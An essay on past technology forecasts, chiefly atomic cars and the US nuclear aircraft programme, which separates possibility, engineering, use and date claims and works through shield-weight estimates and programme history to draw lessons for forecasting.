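# Conceptual technology forecasts that failed or stalled, and what they imply for forecasts about AI

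## What a conceptual forecast claims and how it can fail

A conceptual forecast is a prediction of a technology or a danger, reached mainly by reasoning from known principles before a working example exists. Several twentieth-century forecasts came true. Engineers worked out on paper that rockets could reach orbit, and H. G. Wells put atomic bombs into a novel three decades before anyone built one. But atomic cars and nuclear aircraft never entered use, fusion power stations do not yet supply electricity, and fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth have not come true. Many predictions about artificial intelligence, both hopeful and fearful, have the same form, since they concern systems that nobody has yet built. The older forecasts offer some evidence about how far to trust these predictions, provided one can identify exactly what failed in each case.

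The method's best-known defender is Eric Drexler, the engineer whose books popularised nanotechnology. He calls it exploratory engineering. His favourite example, given in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009), is spaceflight. In the early twentieth century nobody had the metalworking or the experience to build a large aerospace vehicle. But physicists understood rocket propulsion well, and engineers could estimate the strength and weight of a big aluminium structure with reasonable accuracy, so they correctly concluded that multistage chemical rockets could reach orbit. Drexler, quoted in the blog post *My Critique Of Drexler*, says such work studies "the timeless implications of known physical law", as distinct from the time-bound consequences of what people do. The essay *Theoretical Applied Science*, which describes a similar method, excludes designing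 wormholes, because the physics is too new, and promising a breakthrough in long-range weather forecasting, because that would take a new scientific theory and not just better engineering.

Within those limits, the method yields no dates or prices, but popular forecasts usually go beyond them. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* said that a Cadillac might weigh 100 pounds, that building things molecule by molecule breaks no physical law, and that the ability to do so was "a few decades away". The claim about physics doesn't support the estimate of a few decades.

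### Four claims in one

A conceptual forecast contains four claims. The possibility claim is that the laws of nature allow the technology. The engineering claim is that people can build it with obtainable materials and skill. The use claim is that people will choose it over its rivals at its real cost and risk. The date claim is that this will happen by a certain time.

Suppose a resident of a block of flats predicts that there will be a swimming pool on the roof by next summer. The laws of physics allow a pool on a roof, but this roof may not be strong enough. A pool ten metres by five and a metre and a half deep holds 75 tonnes of water, so somebody has to check the beams. If the beams are strong enough, the owners still have to prefer paying for the pool to walking to the public baths. If they vote for it, the builders may not come until autumn. Each step depends on the ones before it,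 so the chance that the forecast comes true is the product of the chances of each step, given that the earlier ones succeed. With invented figures of 100% for the physics, 70% for the beams, 50% for the vote and 30% for the builders, the forecast has about a one in ten chance of coming true, even though the pool is physically possible.

The physicist Lee DuBridge, president of the California Institute of Technology, gave an unusually careful analysis of the forecast for atomic power in a talk to a gas-industry association, *The Future of Atomic Energy* (DuBridge, 1947). He first granted the possibility claim in full. A pound of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits easily, gives as much heat as about 1,500 tons of coal, so 200 tons of it could match the heat from the coal that the United States burned in a year.

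DuBridge then listed the difficulties. The world mined about 1,000 tons of uranium a year, of which only seven were uranium-235, enough to add energy equal to 3% of the American coal supply. Turning the rest into plutonium, another reactor fuel, would multiply the fuel stock by 140, but he called this a possibility that nobody had yet proved practical. Existing reactors ran too cool to make electricity efficiently, and many materials suited to a hotter reactor absorb enough neutrons to stop the reaction. A 100,000-kilowatt plant might cost 25 million dollars. Its power would cost much more than power from coal, so he expected the first users to be those who needed light fuel more than cheap fuel, above all submarines. He thought uranium could become a major source of power in thirty to fifty years, and that it might power perhaps three or four ships within ten. The first nuclear submarine,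 USS Nautilus, put to sea in 1955.

### Ways of not coming true

Events refute a forecast when they contradict one of its claims, and it matters which one. In November 1945 The Michigan Daily's *Atomic Power To Affect Daily Life* (1945) reported the opinion of W. Carl Rufus, an astronomy professor, that atomic energy might revolutionise everyday life within a year or two. By 1947 that period had passed without such a revolution, which refuted only the forecast's date.

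The British chemist Frederick Soddy (1912), in *Transmutation, a Vital Problem of the Future*, expected one ton of uranium or thorium to do the work of a million tons of coal. That figure was about right, but he was wrong about how the energy would be released. He hoped that someone would learn to speed up the natural radioactive decay of these elements. Clark Goodman stated in a November 1945 paper for the American Petroleum Institute that nobody can control the rate of such decay. Fission released the energy instead, and Soddy could not have known about it because it was discovered a quarter of a century after he wrote.

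People can also stop working towards a forecast that nothing has refuted, usually because a rival does the job better or more cheaply. Popular hopes for atomic cars and aeroplanes had died down by the late 1940s, according to the teaching site History Matters. *Exercising caution in the face of techno-optimism*, Achintya Rao's review of Vaclav Smil's 2023 book on failed inventions, recounts how airships carried cargo and paying passengers before aeroplanes and jet engines took over. The engineering claim for airships had held for decades, but the use claim failed. That kind of failure can reverse if costs change, which is why airships still have advocates.

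Fusion power is the usual example of a stalled forecast, one whose dates have passed without it being realised or refuted. Fumento (2017), in *State of the Union*, complained that its proponents had been promising it within thirty years for the past sixty, but he did not take the false starts as proof that it is impossible, because many failed attempts also preceded the first aeroplane. That reasoning is sound, but each missed date still makes the next one from the same people less credible, even if it does not weaken the claim that fusion is possible. Travel through near-vacuum tubes has stalled for even longer. Rao, drawing on Smil's book, notes that the idea is over two centuries old and that nineteenth-century enthusiasts seriously considered covering the 600 km from London to Edinburgh in minutes. Then as now, he writes, the promoters seem to have treated the logistics as a secondary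 problem.

A forecast is pending until its date arrives. DuBridge's window of thirty to fifty years ended somewhere between 1977 and 1997, so a critic who cited nuclear power's small share of electricity in 1960 would have been counting a pending forecast as a failure.

### Benefits and dangers

For a forecast of a benefit to come true, all four claims must hold, including the claim that people will want the thing and pay for it, but a danger can arise without a market. *H. G. Wells Envisions Atomic Bomb 30 Years ahead of Time*, which first appeared in Scientific American in 1914 as a notice of Wells's new novel, traced the bomb in the story to Soddy's book on radium. An atomic car would have needed millions of buyers who could have chosen a petrol car instead. The bomb needed one government that wanted it badly enough to pay for the enormous plants at Oak Ridge, so cost, the usual reason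 hopeful forecasts fail, did not stop it.

Danger forecasts are more fragile in one respect, because people act on them. In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned that the world would soon run short of wheat. Soddy explained that modern farming depended on nitrogen compounds, a large part of which came from finite nitrate beds in Chile. Companies then spent years and great sums on plants that used Norwegian water power or coal-fired turbines to take nitrogen from the air. The famine that Crookes called inevitable did not come. His forecast looks like a failure in a bare list of predictions and outcomes, but the famine is better called an averted danger, a real one that people prevented.

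Soddy went on to argue that coal would run out in the same way, perhaps sooner than the most pessimistic expected. Thirty-five years later DuBridge put the known deposits at 4,000 years' supply at the current rate of use. On his figure a coal famine was never close, so nobody had averted one. The two cases look identical in a list of outcomes, because the predicted shortage didn't happen in either. Telling them apart requires establishing what would have happened had nobody responded, which such a list doesn't include. The question is sharpest for the collider fears, since there may never have been anything to avert.

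### The physics behind the nuclear forecasts

A nucleus weighs slightly less than the protons and neutrons that make it up, and the missing mass corresponds to the energy released when they joined. In Goodman's example, helium's two protons and two neutrons weigh 4.0324 units apart and 4.0029 units together. Binding energy per particle is low in the lightest elements, highest in those of medium weight, and somewhat lower again in uranium. Energy is therefore released both when light nuclei join (fusion) and when heavy nuclei split (fission). Turning hydrogen into helium releases about seven times as much energy per pound as fission. But nuclei are positively charged and repel one another, so they fuse in quantity only at very high temperatures, such as those inside the Sun.

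Fission works at ordinary temperatures because a neutron has no charge and can easily enter a uranium-235 nucleus. The nucleus then deforms like a struck drop of liquid (the UCF Pressbooks textbook's comparison), narrows at the waist and breaks into two fragments and a few new neutrons. If on average at least one of these neutrons splits another nucleus, the reaction sustains itself. A lump of fuel that is too small loses too many neutrons through its surface, so a reactor must hold a critical amount of fuel, however little it burns.

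One fission releases 200 million electronvolts (MeV, a unit for energies on the atomic scale). La Radioactivité's *Fission energy* attributes 165 MeV to the motion of the fragments, 5 to neutrons, 6 to gamma rays (light of very high energy), 11 to the later radioactivity of the fragments and 13 to neutrinos, which escape. The fragments stop inside the fuel and heat it. The neutrons and gamma rays carry little more than a twentieth of the total, but they pass through metal and people, and it takes a lot of material to stop them. Goodman mentioned shields several feet thick around the wartime reactors. Engineers have to count the shield weight, the mass of material needed to protect people from the neutrons and gamma rays, as part of any nuclear machine.

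### One very large number

Fissioning a kilogram of uranium-235 releases about 79.4 million megajoules, excluding neutrinos. The nuclear engineer Nick Touran (2020) calculates this by multiplying 193.4 MeV per fission by the number of atoms in a kilogram. Petrol gives 44 to 46 megajoules per kilogram, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Heat Values of Various Fuels*, so uranium-235 holds roughly 1.7 million times as much energy by mass. A 50-litre tank of petrol, about 37 kg, holds as much energy as some 20 milligrams of uranium-235, a cube about a millimetre on each side.

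Uranium's energy advantage over petrol is so large that it is hard to dispute, and it survives almost any error in the estimate. A 1940 newspaper article, *New Source of Power*, reported that a pound of uranium-235 equals three million gallons of petrol and that ten pounds would drive a liner round the oceans indefinitely. The petrol figure is more than ten times too high, but the correct one would have impressed a reader in 1940 just as much. The losses in a real reactor are much larger than this error, because ordinary reactors extract only 5 to 7% of the energy in their fuel and, on Touran's estimate, about 1% of the energy in the uranium that miners dig up. Even so, the World Nuclear Association's figures for working reactors show that uranium yields far more energy per pound than petrol.

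| Fuel | Megajoules per kg | Times petrol (at 46) |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium-235, every atom split | 79,390,000 | 1,700,000 |
| Natural uranium in a fast reactor | 28,000,000 | 610,000 |
| Uranium enriched to 3.5%, ordinary reactor | 3,900,000 | 85,000 |
| Natural uranium, ordinary reactor | 500,000 | 11,000 |

The last row closely matches the European Nuclear Society's *Fuel comparison*, in which a kilogram of natural uranium in a power station replaces nearly 10,000 kg of oil.

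So the forecasters were right about the fuel, but the ratio compares fuels and leaves out the machines that use them. A car carries about 37 kg of petrol, so even a weightless fuel would make it only 37 kg lighter. A nuclear car would also have to carry a critical load of uranium, a cooling system and a shield, none of which shrinks because the fuel is energy-dense. Nuclear power suits a large ship far better, because such a ship would otherwise burn hundreds of tons of fuel and can bear a heavy shield.

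The energy ratio was very good evidence for the possibility claim, but much of the public took it as evidence for the other three as well. Some people saw the mistake at once. Science News' *Cars Will Run on Gas, Not Atomic Power* (1945) ran on 18 August, twelve days after Hiroshima. Goodman warned that shielding might more than cancel the compactness of the fuel, and that few of his listeners would live to drive an atomic car. DuBridge blamed an over-enthusiastic press, and some over-enthusiastic scientists, for the idea that cheap nuclear power was imminent. Both men were speaking to fossil-fuel businesses, which presumably welcomed the message, but their reasons were specific enough for anyone to check.

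### Base rates and reference classes

Learning from such cases requires estimating a base rate, the share of similar past forecasts that came true. The rate depends heavily on the reference class, which is the set of past cases chosen as similar to the case at hand. Goodman discussed atomic engines for ships, trains, trucks, planes and cars. Only ships came into regular use, which gives a base rate of 20%. Adding three other uses from the same paper, all of which arrived (electricity, radioactive materials for medicine and the treatment of materials by radiation), raises the rate to 50%. Both counts are correct, and both concern the same physics. A class drawn from a book about failed inventions will have a base rate near zero, while a class of the examples that Drexler likes to give will have a high one.

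Several kinds of evidence inform such counts, and each bears on different claims. Design studies and test programmes show what a machine would weigh and cost, and are the best check on engineering and use claims. Physics experiments can settle a possibility claim or measure how far off a goal still is. Theoretical safety reviews cover dangers that nobody would willingly test, but they are only as good as the theory they use. Case histories can sometimes establish whether people averted a danger or were never in any, though only one case at a time. Scored forecasts, which are dated predictions that someone later checked, come closest to a true base rate, mostly over short periods. Comparative history supplies reference classes, along with disputes over how to define them. Probability theory gives a rule for how far a base rate should shift one's belief about a single new case, but the numbers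 that go into the rule have to come from the other kinds of evidence.

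## Design studies and tests of atomic cars and aircraft

### The Ford Nucleon

Ford showed its atomic car, the Nucleon, in 1958 as a three-eighths-scale model with no engine or reactor, and never built a full-size version. The passenger cabin sat far forward, and two booms behind it held a round capsule that would have contained the radioactive core in a working car. Drivers would have swapped a spent capsule for a fresh one at a charging station, choosing a core to suit the journey. Ford suggested that one core might last 5,000 miles or more.

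Ford acknowledged that its designers had assumed reactors and their shielding, far too bulky and heavy for a car in 1958, would one day become small and light enough. The company relied on physics for the claim that such a car was possible, assumed the engineering could be done, and designed the car on that basis. This was reasonable for a styling exercise. Reactors can be made smaller, but shielding is much harder to shrink because its thickness depends mainly on how well atoms absorb radiation, which engineering cannot change.

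### What a car's shield would weigh

At the efficiency of an ordinary engine, a reactor producing 100 kW of heat would deliver 25 or 30 kW to the wheels, about what a small family car had in the 1950s. Assuming so little power favors the atomic car in this rough estimate. At 200 MeV (3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules) per fission, the reactor would have to split 3.1 × 10¹⁵ nuclei every second. Each fission immediately emits about 7 MeV of gamma rays, a standard textbook figure slightly above the 6 MeV that La Radioactivité gives, so the reactor would produce about 3.5 kW of gamma rays.

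The driver would sit roughly two metres from the core. At that distance, those 3.5 kW are spread over a sphere of 50 square metres, or 70 watts per square metre. A kilogram of body tissue absorbs about 0.28% of the gamma energy that crosses a square metre, so the driver would absorb 0.2 joules per kilogram every second, or 0.2 gray a second. (The gray measures absorbed radiation, and for gamma rays one gray counts as one sievert, the unit used in safety limits.) Without treatment, a dose of four or five gray kills about half the people who receive it. An unshielded driver would receive that dose in less than half a minute.

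If the driver may receive 10 microsieverts an hour, the shield must cut the radiation from 0.2 gray a second by a factor of about 70 million, which is 26 halvings. *Assessment of Lightweight Mobile Nuclear Power Systems* (Anderson and Rom, 1973), a review of two decades of American work on such reactors, set limits on either side of that dose rate, 2.5 microsieverts an hour for the general public and 25 for radiation workers. In the attenuation tables of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, about 1.3 cm of lead halves a beam of 2 MeV gamma rays, so 26 halvings take about 35 cm. A lead shell that thick around a core of 30 cm radius has a volume of 1.04 cubic metres and weighs about 12 tonnes.

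This estimate leaves out some effects that would lower the amount of lead needed and others that would raise it. The core would absorb some of its own gamma rays. Some gamma rays also scatter inside the lead and still come out, and allowing for them would add perhaps 5 cm, or 3 tonnes. The biggest omission is the neutrons, which lead hardly stops. *Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion*, a 1957 talk by staff of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA, NASA's predecessor), includes a demonstration with a model aeroplane and a radiation source. Lead around the source greatly reduced the gamma dose in the model's nose but barely changed the neutron dose, which fell only when the speaker added paraffin, a hydrogen-rich material. A car would also need a hydrogen-rich layer.

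Changing the assumptions shows how much hope there was of a lighter shield.

| Reactor | Lead thickness | Lead weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 kW, core radius 30 cm | 35 cm | 12 tonnes |
| 10 kW, core radius 30 cm | 30 cm | 9 tonnes |
| 1,000 kW, core radius 30 cm | 39 cm | 14 tonnes |
| 100 kW, core radius 15 cm | 35 cm | 6 tonnes |
| 100 kW, core of no size at all | 35 cm | 2 tonnes |

Ford hoped for smaller reactors, but even if the core had shrunk to a point, the gamma shield alone would have weighed as much as a large American car. Replacing lead with tungsten, a denser metal, would cut the 12 tonnes of shielding to about 9, and NACA's speakers called the gains from such better materials unspectacular.

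The table also shows that a hundredfold increase in power raises the weight by only half, because each halving of the radiation takes the same 1.3 cm of shielding. Anderson and Rom found the same pattern in their designs for large aircraft, with the shield making up a smaller share of the total weight in larger aircraft. The car was therefore the worst candidate of the vehicles that Goodman discussed in 1945.

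A car has two further disadvantages, which carmakers could identify without a test programme. It moves among people, so it needs shielding on every side, whereas a shield meant to protect only the driver could be thin at the back. Its fission products also keep emitting gamma rays after the engine stops. A day later the parked car would still need most of its lead, and somebody leaning on the capsule, much closer than two metres, would receive about ten times the driver's dose.

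### The weight budget of an atomic aeroplane

A large bomber is a far better candidate for nuclear power, and the United States spent fifteen years on one. In May 1946 the Army Air Forces hired the Fairchild company to study whether nuclear energy could drive combat aircraft. In 1951 the study grew into a development programme called Aircraft Nuclear Propulsion, which the Air Force ran jointly with the Atomic Energy Commission. The Air Force wanted a bomber with enough range to leave a base deep inside the United States, reach any target in the world by a roundabout route and return without refuelling. The fullest account of the programme is a 1963 audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which checked federal spending for Congress.

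NACA's talk explained the engineering problem in terms of weight. In a large conventional aeroplane, structure and payload make up half the weight, and engines and fuel make up the other half. A nuclear aeroplane needs almost no fuel, so a reactor and shield can take the fuel's place. If they weigh no more than the fuel did, the aeroplane flies at the same speed with unlimited range. If they weigh more, the engines have to be smaller and the aeroplane flies slower, until beyond a certain weight it cannot fly.

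The B-36, the largest American bomber of the time, weighed up to about 185 tonnes fully loaded. Under NACA's rule, an aeroplane that size could carry engines, a reactor and a shield with a combined weight of about 90 tonnes, but the first serious estimate for the shield alone was 145 tonnes.

That estimate came from the Lexington Project, a study that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran for the Atomic Energy Commission in the summer of 1948. Later accounts disagree about the study's cost and time estimates for the aeroplane, so those figures are a poor test of its foresight. Its conclusions are clearer. According to GAO, the study did not guarantee success but found a strong probability that some version of nuclear flight could be achieved with enough money and competent people. It left open whether the country should pay for it.

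Ellis (1950), in *The Atomic-Powered Aircraft*, a status report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the Department of Defense, lists the Lexington study's assumptions. The team began by guessing a total weight for the aeroplane. It assumed a lift-to-drag ratio of 15, meaning that each pound of thrust holds up 15 pounds of aeroplane, and this gave the thrust and so the weight of the engines. It allowed the whole power plant 65% of the total weight, compared with NACA's half. Subtracting the weight of the engines, core and pipes left an allowance for the shield. The team then worked out how large the core had to be to give up its heat, and how thick a shield of the allowed weight would be around it. It repeated the calculation with heavier aeroplanes until the shield was four feet thick.

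An aircraft flying just below the speed of sound at 49,000 feet, with an engine that used liquid bismuth to carry the heat, would have weighed 950,000 pounds (430 tonnes). At 30,000 feet, where the air is denser and the engines can be smaller, an aircraft with the same system would have weighed 240 tonnes. With a simpler engine that heated the air directly, it would have weighed 410 tonnes even at that height. The team didn't expect any crewed version to fly faster than sound.

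### Oak Ridge's confidence in 1950

Sixteen months later Ellis was more hopeful, seeing "moderately good grounds" for believing that uranium could drive a supersonic aeroplane. He said it was too early to predict accurately, but guessed that a crewed aeroplane of 350,000 to 450,000 pounds (160 to 200 tonnes) could reach the speed of sound at 60,000 feet and stay up for at least 100 hours. It would carry about 200 pounds of uranium-235. The guess depended on a lift-to-drag ratio of about 9 at that speed, whereas Lexington had assumed 3 for supersonic flight.

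No reactor had flown in the meantime, or even driven an engine on the ground, but two estimates had changed. Aerodynamicists now expected better lift at high speed, and physicists including Hans Bethe had calculated that a well-arranged shield around a core four feet across might weigh 100 tonnes instead of 145. Ellis admitted that nobody could really determine the shield's weight without adequate experiments. At the end of the report he added that nobody had yet extracted a single kilowatt of mechanical power from fission, and he recommended building some modest reactors on the ground first.

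The central difficulty was the size of the reactor core. Designers wanted the core as small as possible because a smaller core needs a smaller shield. But a small core has little surface through which to pass heat to the coolant, so its fuel has to run hotter to deliver the same power. Ellis gave rough figures for a bismuth-cooled aeroplane flying just above the speed of sound at 60,000 feet.

| Core diameter | Weight of aeroplane | Hottest fuel surface |
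|---|---|---|
| 15 cm | 75 tonnes | 3,720 °C |
| 46 cm | 104 tonnes | 930 °C |
| 76 cm | 137 tonnes | 710 °C |
| 122 cm | 205 tonnes | 630 °C |

The smallest core would get hot enough to melt tungsten. The largest would put little strain on its fuel but would need an aeroplane heavier than a B-36. Ellis warned that the figures in the middle rows were probably too optimistic, partly because he had assumed the aeroplane would weigh only twice as much as its shield, when three times would have been more realistic at that altitude. With that correction, the 76 cm core needs an aeroplane weighing at least 205 tonnes.

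Ellis also printed four preliminary designs from the Fairchild project. One of them, meant to fly at 1.5 times the speed of sound, weighed 227 tonnes. The reactor and shield took 91 tonnes, the airframe and equipment 79, and the engines with their radiators and pumps 52. That left 4.5 tonnes, or 2% of the total, for the payload, about the weight of one atomic bomb of the period. If the reactor and shield had weighed 5% more than planned, the excess would have used up the payload.

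The designers also set a lenient radiation limit of 25 roentgens (about a quarter of a gray) per crew member per mission. A driver of the car described above would need nearly three years of continuous driving to receive that dose. Ellis pointed out that this limit allowed each person at most eight flights in a lifetime, with no margin for accidents, which made training flights very hard to arrange. He suggested about 5 roentgens a day and accepted that this would require a larger shield.

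His reason for optimism is a common one. He could name two or three promising approaches to each unsolved problem, and he thought so many alternatives made it likely that some combination would work. That would be a strong argument if the alternatives were independent, but in this design they mostly exchanged one difficulty for another. Liquid metal allowed a smaller core but corroded the pipes, while compressed helium avoided the corrosion but needed a larger core. Air cooling avoided both the corrosion and the exotic plumbing, but it required fuel at about 1,370 °C and a still larger core. Because every approach had to fit the same weight budget, having many of them gave less assurance than their number suggested.

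### Direct and indirect engines, and the divided shield

A jet engine compresses air, heats it, lets it expand through a turbine that drives the compressor, and expels it from the back. A nuclear jet heats the air with a reactor instead of burning fuel, and American engineers tried two ways to do this. General Electric worked on the direct cycle, in which the air passed through the reactor. Pratt & Whitney developed the indirect cycle, in which liquid metal carried heat from the reactor to a heat exchanger, a second loop of liquid metal carried it to the engines, and radiators there transferred it to the air.

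NACA's speakers explained why heating air with a reactor is harder than burning fuel in it. In an ordinary combustion chamber the gas is hotter than the walls, which engineers can cool. In a reactor the heat starts inside the solid fuel, so the fuel is always hotter than the air, and melting or corrosion of the fuel limits the temperature. Fission also runs fastest near the middle of a core, so if the uranium is spread evenly, the average wall reaches only about two-thirds of the permitted temperature. Adjusting the distribution raises that to perhaps 85%. Higher temperatures could add considerable thrust. General Electric expected one version of its engine to give 26,000 pounds of thrust with air entering the turbine at about 815 °C, and a later version to give 42,000 pounds at about 925 °C.

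The Atomic Energy Commission declined to choose between the two cycles. In November 1959 it judged the direct cycle to be further ahead, because General Electric had run reactors and tested many components. But air is a poor coolant, so the direct cycle needed a large reactor and a heavy shield. The indirect cycle was expected to allow a smaller core and a lighter aeroplane. However, nobody had ever used its coolant in a reactor, its structural alloy was still under development, and Pratt & Whitney had never built or operated a reactor, even after eight years on the programme.

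Designers also tried to save weight by redistributing the shielding. The crew sat in one place, so the shield could be thinner on the sides that faced away from them. But when the speaker removed the shielding behind the source in NACA's model aeroplane, the dose in the nose rose again, because the aeroplane's structure, the air and the ground scatter radiation back. Designers could also divide the shield, moving part of it from the reactor to the crew compartment. Shielding of the same thickness weighs less there if the compartment is smaller than the reactor assembly. The Fairchild designs put the crew 100 feet from the reactor.

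Lexington had favoured an uncrewed nuclear tug that would tow the crew behind it on a cable about 0.6 miles long. The shield could then be a third to a half as thick, and Ellis estimated that it would weigh under 39 tonnes for a core four feet across. The Air Force studied whether anyone could operate such an aircraft, but the later engine work was for aeroplanes with the crew on board.

A thin shield lets neutrons and gamma rays pour into the airframe. They damage its materials and make some of them radioactive, so ground crews can't easily work on the aeroplane after it lands. The programme therefore had to test tyres, oils, insulation and electronics under radiation. Herbert York, the Defense Department's director of research, complained in July 1959 that much of the money had gone on such work, which was needed only because the designers had divided the shield.

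### What the tests achieved

Over nine days in November 1954, Oak Ridge ran a small reactor called the Aircraft Reactor Experiment. GAO calls it the first known extraction of power from a reactor at the temperatures a jet engine needs. The experiment cost about $4 million, including its buildings.

General Electric went further at a test station in Idaho. In January 1956 a jet engine there ran entirely on heat from a reactor. A second series of tests, in the summer of 1957, tried larger fuel elements and other parts. The third assembly lay horizontally, as it would have to in an aeroplane. In tests between November 1960 and January 1961 it started two jet engines and brought them up to their normal operating range without any chemical fuel. The tests showed repeatedly that heat from a reactor could run a jet engine. But the engines on the stand were not flight engines, as General Electric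 had said in the mid-1950s, and the tests did not involve lifting the assembly or seating a crew in front of it.

Convair modified a B-36 bomber, which became known as the NB-36H, to carry a small working reactor and a shielded crew compartment. Ordinary engines powered every flight, although popular accounts sometimes call it a nuclear-powered aeroplane. The reactor first ran in the air in September 1955, experiments followed from February 1956, and the 47th and last flight took place in March 1957. The flights measured how radiation behaves around an aeroplane in the air, which matters for shield design, and showed that a crew could fly with a running reactor behind them. The Soviet Union flew a Tu-95 bomber with a reactor on board in the 1960s, also on ordinary engines, and stopped at about the same stage.

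The programme ran an engine on nuclear heat and flew a reactor, but it never flew a reactor that powered an engine. In 1960, General Electric planned to test the two together in mid-1965.

### Changing goals and receding dates

Forecasts of the first nuclear flight moved as the programme went on. GAO's history makes it possible to line them up.

| Date and source of forecast | First nuclear flight expected |
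|---|---|
| December 1950, Research and Development Board | engine ready to install by 1956 or 1957 |
| April 1952, Air Force | 1956 or 1957 |
| September 1955, General Electric | second half of 1960 |
| April 1957, Air Force | late 1963 or 1964 |
| July 1960, programme office | mid-1965 |

Over ten years, the expected date of flight moved back by about nine years, and it was always four to seven years away. The work was plainly hard and the funding irregular, but the forecast dates alone can't separate these two causes of delay.

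The programme's funding and goals changed often. GAO counts eight successive versions between April 1952 and March 1961. In April 1953 the National Security Council dropped the programme as not required for national security. That December the Air Force told the Atomic Energy Commission that an intercontinental bomber had the highest priority, and that a nuclear aircraft might fill that role by 1960. By March 1955 the Air Force had written a formal requirement for a nuclear aircraft that would cruise at nine-tenths of the speed of sound or more, dash at supersonic speed over enemy territory and enter service in 1963.

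That version ended in December 1956. The head of the programme later explained that the available materials had turned out not to be good enough once detailed reactor design was under way. The predicted weight rose and the supersonic dash became shorter. Early in 1957 the programme had no flight goal. Its goal then became experimental flight, later a low-flying subsonic bomber, and after that an aircraft that would stay in the air for long periods and launch missiles. In July 1959 it went back to research on reactors.

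The Navy proposed its own nuclear aircraft, a British Princess flying boat fitted with nuclear turboprops, for about $200 million. The Air Force objected to sharing its contractor. After the Soviet Union launched its first satellite in October 1957, a congressional subcommittee urged the President directly to speed up the work. He decided in February 1958 that an early flight for show would delay a useful aircraft.

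An $8 million hangar in Idaho, finished in 1959 for engine tests and flights, was used only for incidental storage during the programme. In Georgia, the Air Force abandoned nearly six miles of road and two bridges that led to a laboratory it had cancelled, and left them to the fire wardens. GAO estimated that major buildings never used as intended cost about $17 million. That is under 2% of the programme's total cost, so wasteful construction alone doesn't explain the failure.

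In March 1961 President Kennedy ended the programme. He told Congress that the chance of a militarily useful aircraft in the foreseeable future was "still very remote", and that a first experimental flight would cost at least another billion dollars. Over 7,000 people were working on it for contractors. The work had lasted 15 years and cost about $1,040 million, paid roughly equally by the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission, but nobody had built a prototype aircraft.

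GAO concluded that such a complex effort could not reach its goal efficiently without some stability in its objectives. The Defense Department agreed. The Air Force accepted the principle but said it had adjusted the goal as its estimates of achievable technology and its own needs changed. This defence has some merit, because in 1957 three review groups found that the supersonic bomber was beyond current technology or far too difficult to schedule. Keeping that goal would have made the programme more stable but would not have produced an aeroplane. The changing objectives were partly a cause of delay and partly a sign that the engineering claim did not hold at the performance the customer wanted.

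### Infeasible or unwanted

The projects may have failed because engineers could not solve the problems of materials and shield weight, or because the customer lost interest while the engineers were making progress toward a solution. There is good evidence for each explanation.

The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers concluded in May 1959 that reactor technology had advanced far enough to fly an experimental aircraft on the direct cycle. In June the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the Secretary of Defense that they saw considerable military potential in nuclear aircraft, but couldn't state a requirement for one or say what weapon it would carry. Both statements fit the view that the aircraft was unwanted. But York judged in July that after 13 years and $900 million the programme was still at least four years from a machine that could "just barely fly".

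But York and the scientific advisers largely agreed on the facts, and both thought an aeroplane could get off the ground within a few years. They disagreed over whether one that could barely fly was worth having. Supporters replied that early aircraft always perform poorly and that aviation had always advanced in steps. York answered that an engine built from existing materials had little or no room for improvement, so a poor first aircraft would not lead to better ones. The programme ended before anyone could settle the question.

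An aeroplane that flew on nuclear heat was probably feasible in the 1960s, but a nuclear bomber that outperformed its rivals was not, and the rivals kept improving. The ballistic missile programme had started in the same year as the aircraft programme. In January 1957 three B-52 bombers flew around the world without landing, refuelling from tankers on the way, which gave the Air Force much of the range it had wanted from a reactor. By July 1959 the Deputy Secretary of Defense could cite a departmental study which found that nuclear aircraft offered no substantial improvement over chemically fuelled ones. The engineering claim could not be separated from the claim about usefulness, because engineers had to deliver whatever performance would beat the alternatives.

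Safety was also an obstacle to flight tests. In December 1957 a committee on hazards advised against peacetime test flights over the continental United States if a crash could release a significant amount of fission products. The flights would have to start from a coast or an island and stay over the ocean. A year later the Atomic Energy Commission decided that none of its own sites could be the base for flight tests. By then the Air Force had paid for the design of a runway in Idaho.

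NASA's later work provides a partial check, because its engineers studied light reactors between 1964 and 1973 without pressure from a bomber programme to fly early. Anderson and Rom reported that two decades of work, including the military programme, had "not yet demonstrated technical feasibility". The engineers did have possible solutions to the main problems, some of which had been tested. In one fuel rod, 21% of the heavy atoms had fissioned without the rod failing, compared with about 3% in commercial reactors. Two-foot-wide models of a reactor in its containment vessel had hit concrete at up to 332 metres a second without bursting. Another experiment suggested that melted fuel might spread its heat safely inside the vessel.

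But their reactor was heavier than the designers of 1950 had hoped. It produced 300 megawatts of heat and weighed 210 tonnes with its shield, while the supersonic design that Ellis printed had allowed 91 tonnes for a 558-megawatt reactor and its shield. Most of the difference probably comes from stricter safety standards. The 1973 design limited the radiation dose nine metres away, in every direction, to the level allowed for the public, and it included a vessel meant to survive a crash. Anderson and Rom thought the reactor might go into an aircraft of about 450 tonnes, roughly the size Lexington had estimated in 1948 for its high-altitude version. Lexington's estimate, which Ellis had considered too gloomy, held up better than his revision of it.

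Anderson and Rom thought that, besides the technology, a nuclear aircraft would require an application with sufficient need, about twenty years of steady commitment, low enough costs, compliance with strict safety rules and a favourable political climate. By the time they wrote, a policy decision had ended NASA's work on nuclear power and propulsion.

The Joint Chiefs couldn't define a mission for a nuclear aircraft without a proven engine, and nobody would pay to prove the engine without a mission. In the late 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission had complained that it might develop a reactor capable of sustained flight and then find that there was no requirement for it. Nuclear flight remained possible in principle throughout, but the materials of the day allowed only a poor aeroplane, and missiles and tankers then removed the need for one.

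### A nuclear engine without a crew

An aircraft without a crew can do without most of the shield, which Anderson and Rom identified as the heaviest part of the power plant. NACA speakers said in 1957 that shielding would restrict missiles less, although some components would still need protection. The office that managed the nuclear bomber also oversaw Project Pluto, an uncrewed cruise missile with a nuclear ramjet. A ramjet uses its own forward speed to compress air, so it needs no turbine. Pluto's reactor ran at about 500 megawatts for about five minutes on a stand in Nevada in May 1964. The Pentagon cancelled the project that July. Intercontinental missiles could already reach the same targets faster, and nobody had a good answer for where to test a low-flying missile with an unshielded reactor.

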